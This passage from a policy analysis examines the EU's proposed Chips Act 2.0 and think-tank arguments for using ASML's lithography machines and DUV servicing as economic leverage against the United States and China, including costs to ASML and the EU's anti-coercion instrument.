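There is no dedicated budget yet. The Commission says it can only request operating funds for 2028 to 2034 later, because governments and the Parliament are still negotiating the EU's long-term budget. The European chip industry's association, ESIA, was still asking for ring-fenced funds in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), published on 5 November. Strategic projects could receive EU money, which might ease the subsidy race, but national aid would continue.

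The proposal is much less strict about foreign ownership than Japan was with JSR. Its definition of a "domestic" company includes those owned by firms from any country that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan belong to it, but China does not. A European supplier would therefore keep its domestic status after an American takeover.

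The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so the 2023 Act remains in force for now. The Parliament's industry committee received the proposal in June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Ministers debated it on 24 September (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026), but on 3 December they debated other industrial laws (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). On 2 December, the European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, called for faster procedures and less paperwork in its paper *Chips Act 2.0*.

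### Leverage or insurance

Bruegel reached much the same conclusion as ECFR three weeks before the Commission published its plan, arguing that Europe cannot realistically make leading-edge chips in the near future. Money is only part of the problem, because Asia's factories also rely on a dense network of suppliers that took decades to build and on know-how held by a few experienced engineers. Taiwan and South Korea have little reason to share that know-how. European customers might also refuse to pay more for European chips.

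Bruegel recommends that Europe become indispensable instead, for three reasons: other powers would need its cooperation, they would have to fear its retaliation, and their companies would want it to stay stable and well supplied. The American controls on lithography illustrate the first reason, since they needed Dutch support, but they are also a warning, because Washington still extended its own law to some of ASML's machines. The German Marshall Fund also wants the EU to build on its strengths. The think-tanks' agreement carries some weight, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and much less on cases where indispensability has protected a country.

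The argument for home production starts from the danger that a pandemic, an earthquake or a war will leave suppliers unable to deliver. Leverage can help only when a government has chosen to cut off supplies and could restore them. The shortages behind the 2023 Act arose largely because suppliers could not deliver, so threats from Brussels would not have got Europe's carmakers more chips. Factories in Europe could have helped if they had made the right chips.

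That condition matters because a leading-edge foundry would do little for a carmaker that needs older, simpler chips. Even a European factory making the right chips offers limited protection if the wafers still have to go to China for packaging, as Nexperia's customers discovered in 2025. The case for insurance is therefore most convincing for mature chips and packaging, where Europe already has many of the customers and a shortage can quickly stop production lines.

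The case is weaker for AI chips, but it is growing. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below five nanometres. If supplies stopped, existing data centres would keep running for a time, but they could not expand and would eventually struggle to replace old processors. The proposed foundry would offer protection from 2030 at the earliest, and it would have to find the customers that Intel could not. On present evidence, the foundry is harder to justify than support for mature chips or equipment makers.

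### Can governments pick irreplaceable products?

ECFR's approach is also hard for officials to apply. ASML is clearly hard to replace today, but this would have been much harder to predict decades ago, when government support might have mattered most. Gehrke and Ringhof's tests are better at assessing existing positions than at predicting new ones, and their example of Nokia and Ericsson shows how a change in technology can threaten even a market leader.

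Governments have limited expertise for the task. Bruegel notes that few officials work only on chips, even in countries with large chip industries. Companies know far more, but any company that wants a subsidy has a reason to call its product indispensable. The public-private partnerships that Malaponti recommends would give officials better information but also give companies more opportunity to lobby.

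Defending proven strengths is therefore safer than trying to pick future ones. For new technologies, the EU could support several options at once through research facilities open to many companies, as it does with the pilot lines. Chips Act 2.0 would add support for photonic chips, which use light to carry and process data. Europe already leads several segments of this field, and the support would put less money at risk than a leading-edge foundry.

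Even a correct choice may not stay correct, because others have a reason to develop alternatives to a product they depend on, as China is trying to do in lithography. The EU would have to review its choices regularly and be willing to end support for companies that customers no longer need, which is politically difficult once jobs depend on that support.

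## Chip tools as a means of pressure on Washington and Beijing

ECFR's writers also see chip tools as a possible means of economic deterrence, which is discouraging another government's economic pressure by credibly threatening to retaliate. Gehrke argued for using such deterrence against the United States in *Brussels hold'em*, published in March 2025, shortly after a 25% American tariff on steel and aluminium hit the EU. A year later he and Schmelzer made a similar argument about China.

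### Deterring Washington

The title refers to Donald Trump's remark to Volodymyr Zelensky that "you don't have the cards". Trump believed that Europe would lose any trade fight because it needs American buyers. But Gehrke argues that the two sides have a "mutual asymmetric dependency", deliberately sharing its initials with mutual assured destruction. Each depends on the other for different things, so each can hurt the other. As a precedent, he cites Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, who went to Washington in 2018 with both threats and offers and headed off tariffs on European cars.

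But Canada and Mexico had also threatened retaliation, and Trump imposed tariffs on them anyway. Gehrke accepts that Trump partly wants the tariffs themselves, to bring factories home and pay for tax cuts, but thinks he respects power above all. That only partly answers the objection. If tariffs are the goal, a threat will deter Trump only if he expects retaliation to hurt him more than the tariffs help him. The 2018 case does not settle the matter either, because Juncker's offers may have mattered more than his threats.

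Gehrke sorts Europe's options into five groups, which are trade, digital services and intellectual property, critical technology and infrastructure, finance, and contacts between people. He scores each option from 1 to 10 for the damage it could do to Europe, with 10 the worst. He calls the scores indicative, says the possible harm needs more research, and recommends no option over another. One of his tools for critical technology is the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which is awkward to use for pressure because of its military-use test and national licensing.

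His firm recommendations are for a published doctrine on economic power and an "economic deterrence tsar", who would report to the Commission president and negotiate for the whole EU, as Michel Barnier did over Brexit. Willing governments, possibly including the Dutch, would form a steering group, with Britain as an associate. A solidarity fund, financed by tariffs and digital fines, would compensate the countries and industries that suffered most.

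### How a cut-off would reach American compute

If the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to TSMC, Nvidia would still receive processors, because TSMC already owns the machines that print them. The cut-off would limit growth. Without new machines, a chipmaker that planned to expand its capacity by 30% a year would fall 23% short of its planned capacity after one year and 41% short after two, so American AI companies would notice the shortage gradually.

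The AI boom has made such a threat stronger than it was when Gehrke wrote. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand for ASML's machines is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, so chipmakers could not easily make up for missed deliveries. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would work faster than stopping sales. Either way, TSMC and other Asian manufacturers, with which Europe has no dispute, would suffer first. European buyers of AI chips would face the same shortage as American ones.

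ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* proposes using lithography exports as leverage to secure compute for European developers and access to the best foreign AI models, and to discourage companies from selling Europe downgraded versions. The EU has good reason to want such a deal, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centres together would probably provide about 2% of the world's compute. The article does not say which machines Europe should threaten to withhold or how much access it should demand.

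In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of AI chips to many EU countries (ECFR counts 18), and the EU barely reacted. Trump later dropped the limits but, according to the article, used the threat of new ones to make the EU weaken its digital rules. Biden had exempted the Netherlands, so the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, had little reason of its own to respond. ECFR also expects some governments to resist using lithography as leverage because of the cost to the Dutch.

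### Rare earths and the proposal to stop DUV servicing

China showed in 2025 how quickly a country can do harm by controlling a chokepoint. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, wind turbines and weapons, and Europe buys almost all of its supply from China. On 4 April, days after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths and magnets. ECFR's *Lethal weapon* (2025) warned that European factories were close to shutting down. Applicants also had to hand over details of their customers, products and production methods, which could help Beijing target future restrictions more precisely.

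On 9 October China announced much broader controls. *A blow dealt to Europe's defence* (Kalwasiński and Bogusz, 2025) reports that from December, a product made outside China would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Washington had applied the same kind of extraterritorial rule to ASML. China's rule also threatened the company, which uses rare earths in its lithography and inspection systems. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, played down the danger and said the company held stocks, according to *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* (Tom's Hardware).

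Later that month an ECFR article suggested that the EU could respond by restricting maintenance and spare parts for European-supplied DUV machines, on which Chinese chipmakers still depend heavily. It also listed jet engines, machine tools and gas turbines as possible sources of leverage. The aim of this pressure would be an agreement that kept basic industrial goods moving and gave Europe time to find other sources of rare earths.

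Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban* gave the idea a different emphasis, describing a ban on selling machines. A sales ban would not affect the many machines that Chinese factories already own. The outlet had to amend the article to make clear that the idea came from a think-tank.

### "Escalate to negotiate"

ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* (Gehrke and Schmelzer, March 2026) accepts that Europe should reduce its dependence on China but argues that de-risking is not enough. New mines, factories and supplier networks take years to build, while a government can stop exports in days. China and the United States are also working to keep Europe dependent on them, and officials often do not know where the next shortage will occur.

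The paper's example of this ignorance is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company, and China blocked exports from its packaging plant there. Carmakers around the world ran short of cheap parts. According to the paper, few people would have picked Nexperia as a chokepoint. The case supports the paper's point about intelligence, but it also shows the risk of escalation, since the Dutch measure set off the Chinese one.

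They want the EU to "escalate to negotiate", which means inflicting or threatening harm to reach a settlement, and then stepping back. The EU would need measures that hurt, clear statements of what would trigger them, and enough unity for Beijing to believe the threat. A threat deters only if the harm it would cause, multiplied by the chance that it is carried out, is greater than what the other side hopes to gain. A harsh measure that governments will probably veto may therefore deter less than a milder one they would use.

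This paper also scores its options from 1 to 10, but its scale measures escalation. Private warnings, public signals and investigations score 1, while embargoes and a near-total break in trade score 10. The scores cannot be compared with those in *Brussels hold'em*, because a step that does Europe little harm can still provoke Beijing badly.

Gehrke and Schmelzer see export restrictions as a strong but difficult option. These restrictions can slow production in China and target individual industries, but their cost to Europe is "hyper-localised", and for most products the EU would need help from Japan or the United States. Import restrictions spread the burden over more countries and industries but usually take longer to work.

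### How the anti-coercion instrument could limit exports

Because national governments decide on dual-use licences and EU sanctions need unanimity, Gehrke and Schmelzer turn to the anti-coercion instrument (ACI), a law in force since December 2023. It allows the EU to respond when a foreign state uses trade or investment measures to force a change in EU or national policy. Possible responses include tariffs, limits on services, and export licences or quotas. In effect, the EU could temporarily control exports of chip tools and restrict the work of service engineers.

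The Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. The Council, where national ministers vote, then has about eight weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. If talks with the foreign government fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and national representatives vote on them. Both votes need a qualified majority, which usually means 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands has about 4% of that population and could not block a measure alone. It would need at least three allies, and the group together would need more than 35% of the population.

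Gehrke wants a faster procedure that could produce an emergency decision within, for example, 72 hours. Lukas Schaupp's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026), from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), identifies the first vote as the main obstacle, because hesitant governments can stop the process before anyone discusses a response. It proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and leaving the response to member states. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) also argue, in *Europe needs new trade tools*, that the EU already has the tool it needs but lacks the political will to use it. If they are right, a shorter deadline would not help much.

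China cited national security for its rare-earth controls and was responding mainly to American tariffs, so the EU would legally have to show that Beijing was trying to change European policy. ECFR's best evidence is that, in return for supplies, China asked for an end to EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars and for looser controls on dual-use exports.

### What a cut-off would cost ASML

ASML expects sales of €44bn to €45bn in 2026, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). It expects about 20% of those sales to come from China, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). At the middle of that range, its Chinese sales would be worth about €8.9bn, mostly from DUV, since ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China.

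The cost of a servicing ban is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of ASML's service income comes from China. Huxiu gives worldwide service and upgrade revenue of €3.3bn for the third quarter of 2026, or €13.2bn a year at that rate. If China's share of that were also 20%, a ban would cost about €2.6bn a year. The remaining €6.3bn would come from machines.

| Measure, for one year | Lost sales |
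|---|---|
| Stop servicing, parts and upgrades only | About €2.6bn |
| Stop everything, but sell half the machines elsewhere | About €5.8bn |
| Stop everything, with no other buyers | About €8.9bn |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because Chinese customers would hesitate to buy machines that nobody would maintain. The highest is probably too high while the AI boom lasts, because ASML could probably find other buyers for some of the machines meant for China. The company had planned to raise its immersion DUV capacity by about 30% in 2027 but no longer thinks this will be enough, according to JRJ's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). JPMorgan's 10% estimate for the MATCH Act, half of China's current share, also suggests a partial loss.

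Even so, one company, its suppliers and its home region would bear almost all the cost. Gehrke's solidarity fund is meant to address this problem, but it would need billions of euros a year for this measure alone, and tariff revenue would vary with the dispute. The fund would also have to cover Chinese retaliation against other industries. Dutch ministers would have little reason to support the threat unless the money were available beforehand.

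### Whether Europe controls ASML

Gehrke counts certain chokepoints among Europe's "cards", but Washington also has power over ASML because the company's machines use American technology, including the EUV light source. If Europe withheld EUV machines to put pressure on the United States, Washington could block exports of the light source. ASML could then not complete machines for any customer, and Europe might suffer before the United States did.

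American law lets Europe tighten its export controls on China but limits how far it can relax them. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, notes that EU governments would quickly run into US extraterritorial rules if they offered to loosen restrictions on DUV machines. That weakens "escalate to negotiate", which requires Europe to be able to restore what it has withheld. For now, Europe could stop the servicing that American rules allow and later resume it. But the MATCH Act would restrict servicing too. If Congress passes it, Washington could impose the cut-off itself, and Brussels would have little left that it could threaten to withhold from China or offer to restore.

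A European ban would also work much less well if Japan's Nikon and Canon took over ASML's customers. Both companies make DUV machines too, as PC Gamer's *Thinktank recommends the EU hit China where it hurts* points out. According to Atlantic Council's *Europe's rare earth strategy is betting on allies*, China banned dual-use exports to Japan, including rare earths and magnets, in January 2026. This may make Tokyo more willing to cooperate, but it could also make it more cautious. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, published by the American Council on Foreign Relations, calls for joint economic deterrence by Europe and the United States. That could solve the problem with China, but it would be hard to combine with threats against Washington.

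### Would the threat destroy its own value?

Like earlier controls, a cut-off would encourage China to replace ASML, as Dassen argued about the MATCH Act in October 2026. Around the same time, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography companies had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). ASML has an interest in both claims, since it wants to keep its Chinese customers and reassure investors. The claims are still consistent, because a servicing ban would give Chinese companies the motivation Fouquet said they lacked. Investors are more worried than Fouquet about Chinese competition, and Huxiu reports that rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough in July caused equipment makers' shares to fall sharply.

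On aircraft parts, the October article answers that Beijing plans to do without foreign components anyway and that restrictions would delay it. That is also plausible for lithography, but the value of a ban depends on how long each side would need to replace the other's supplies. A ban that gave Europe three years to find other rare earth suppliers could be worthwhile if China needed ten to replace ASML. If China needed only four, Europe would have used up one of its best sources of influence for little gain. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either period.

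MERICS, which favours a tougher response to China, has a different objection to bargaining with chip tools. It warns that trading real security controls for economic concessions would set a dangerous precedent, because Beijing would learn that it could weaken limits on military technology by cutting off rare earths. Gehrke and Schmelzer likewise refuse to treat cyber-security and critical infrastructure as bargaining chips, but they do not draw an equally clear line for export controls. A workable line would be to threaten to restrict only sales and servicing that governments now allow, and never to offer to relax an existing security control. But Dutch officials would still have to explain why they were targeting trade they had judged safe enough to license.

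In a 2026 opinion piece on PubAffairs Bruxelles, Gehrke argues that Europeans count the visible cost of confronting China but overlook the cost of doing nothing, which grows each year as cheap Chinese exports weaken European industry. He adds that fear of retaliation stops governments from even discussing stronger measures. This is a good argument for some response, but it does not show that chip tools are the right one, especially when import restrictions would share the burden more fairly.

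Andrew Small, an ECFR colleague who commented on *Beijing hold'em*, favours a "swarm" of small measures. Small restrictions could spread the cost across countries and would be less likely to provoke a severe response than one large cut-off. They would also be easier to reverse one by one as talks progressed. But the EU would have to agree on each one, and Beijing might dismiss each as minor. This approach suits a long trade dispute better than a crisis in which factories are weeks from running out of magnets.

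### What the EU has done

The EU has not yet adopted the DUV proposal or imposed countermeasures under the ACI. In October 2025 von der Leyen said the EU was considering all possible measures against China's rare-earth controls, according to PYMNTS's *Brussels Considers Trade Response to China's Rare Earth Restrictions* (2025). Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, and China suspended the October controls for a year. Gehrke and Schmelzer credit American counter-pressure for the suspension, which fits their view of deterrence, although they also say that Trump's policies provoked the controls.

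The best evidence that a European threat could work comes from the dispute over Greenland. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin argues that Europe's threat to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) showed that Trump responds to pressure. The threat did not involve chip tools, though, and one case cannot show how much it influenced him. GPPi also thinks Beijing believes it has little to lose in Europe.

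The Commission has mostly continued its de-risking policy towards China. In June 2026 the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, called for a new instrument that might force companies to diversify their suppliers, according to Bermingham (2026), in *EU needs a 'dedicated instrument' to unwind China dependencies, trade chief says*. A month earlier a European diplomat had told Bermingham that "we have little leverage here". In July the Commission began to set up a task force to prepare for a possible trade conflict with China and look for other sources of rare earths (Ma (2026), in *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety*).

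On 9 November 2026, the day before the truce was due to expire, China extended it by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). The controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology that China announced in October 2025 will stay suspended until 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). Washington also prolonged its suspension of a rule that extends export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs*, 2026). The truce has never covered China's April 2025 licensing rules, so European companies still need Beijing's permission to buy the rare earths and magnets those rules cover.
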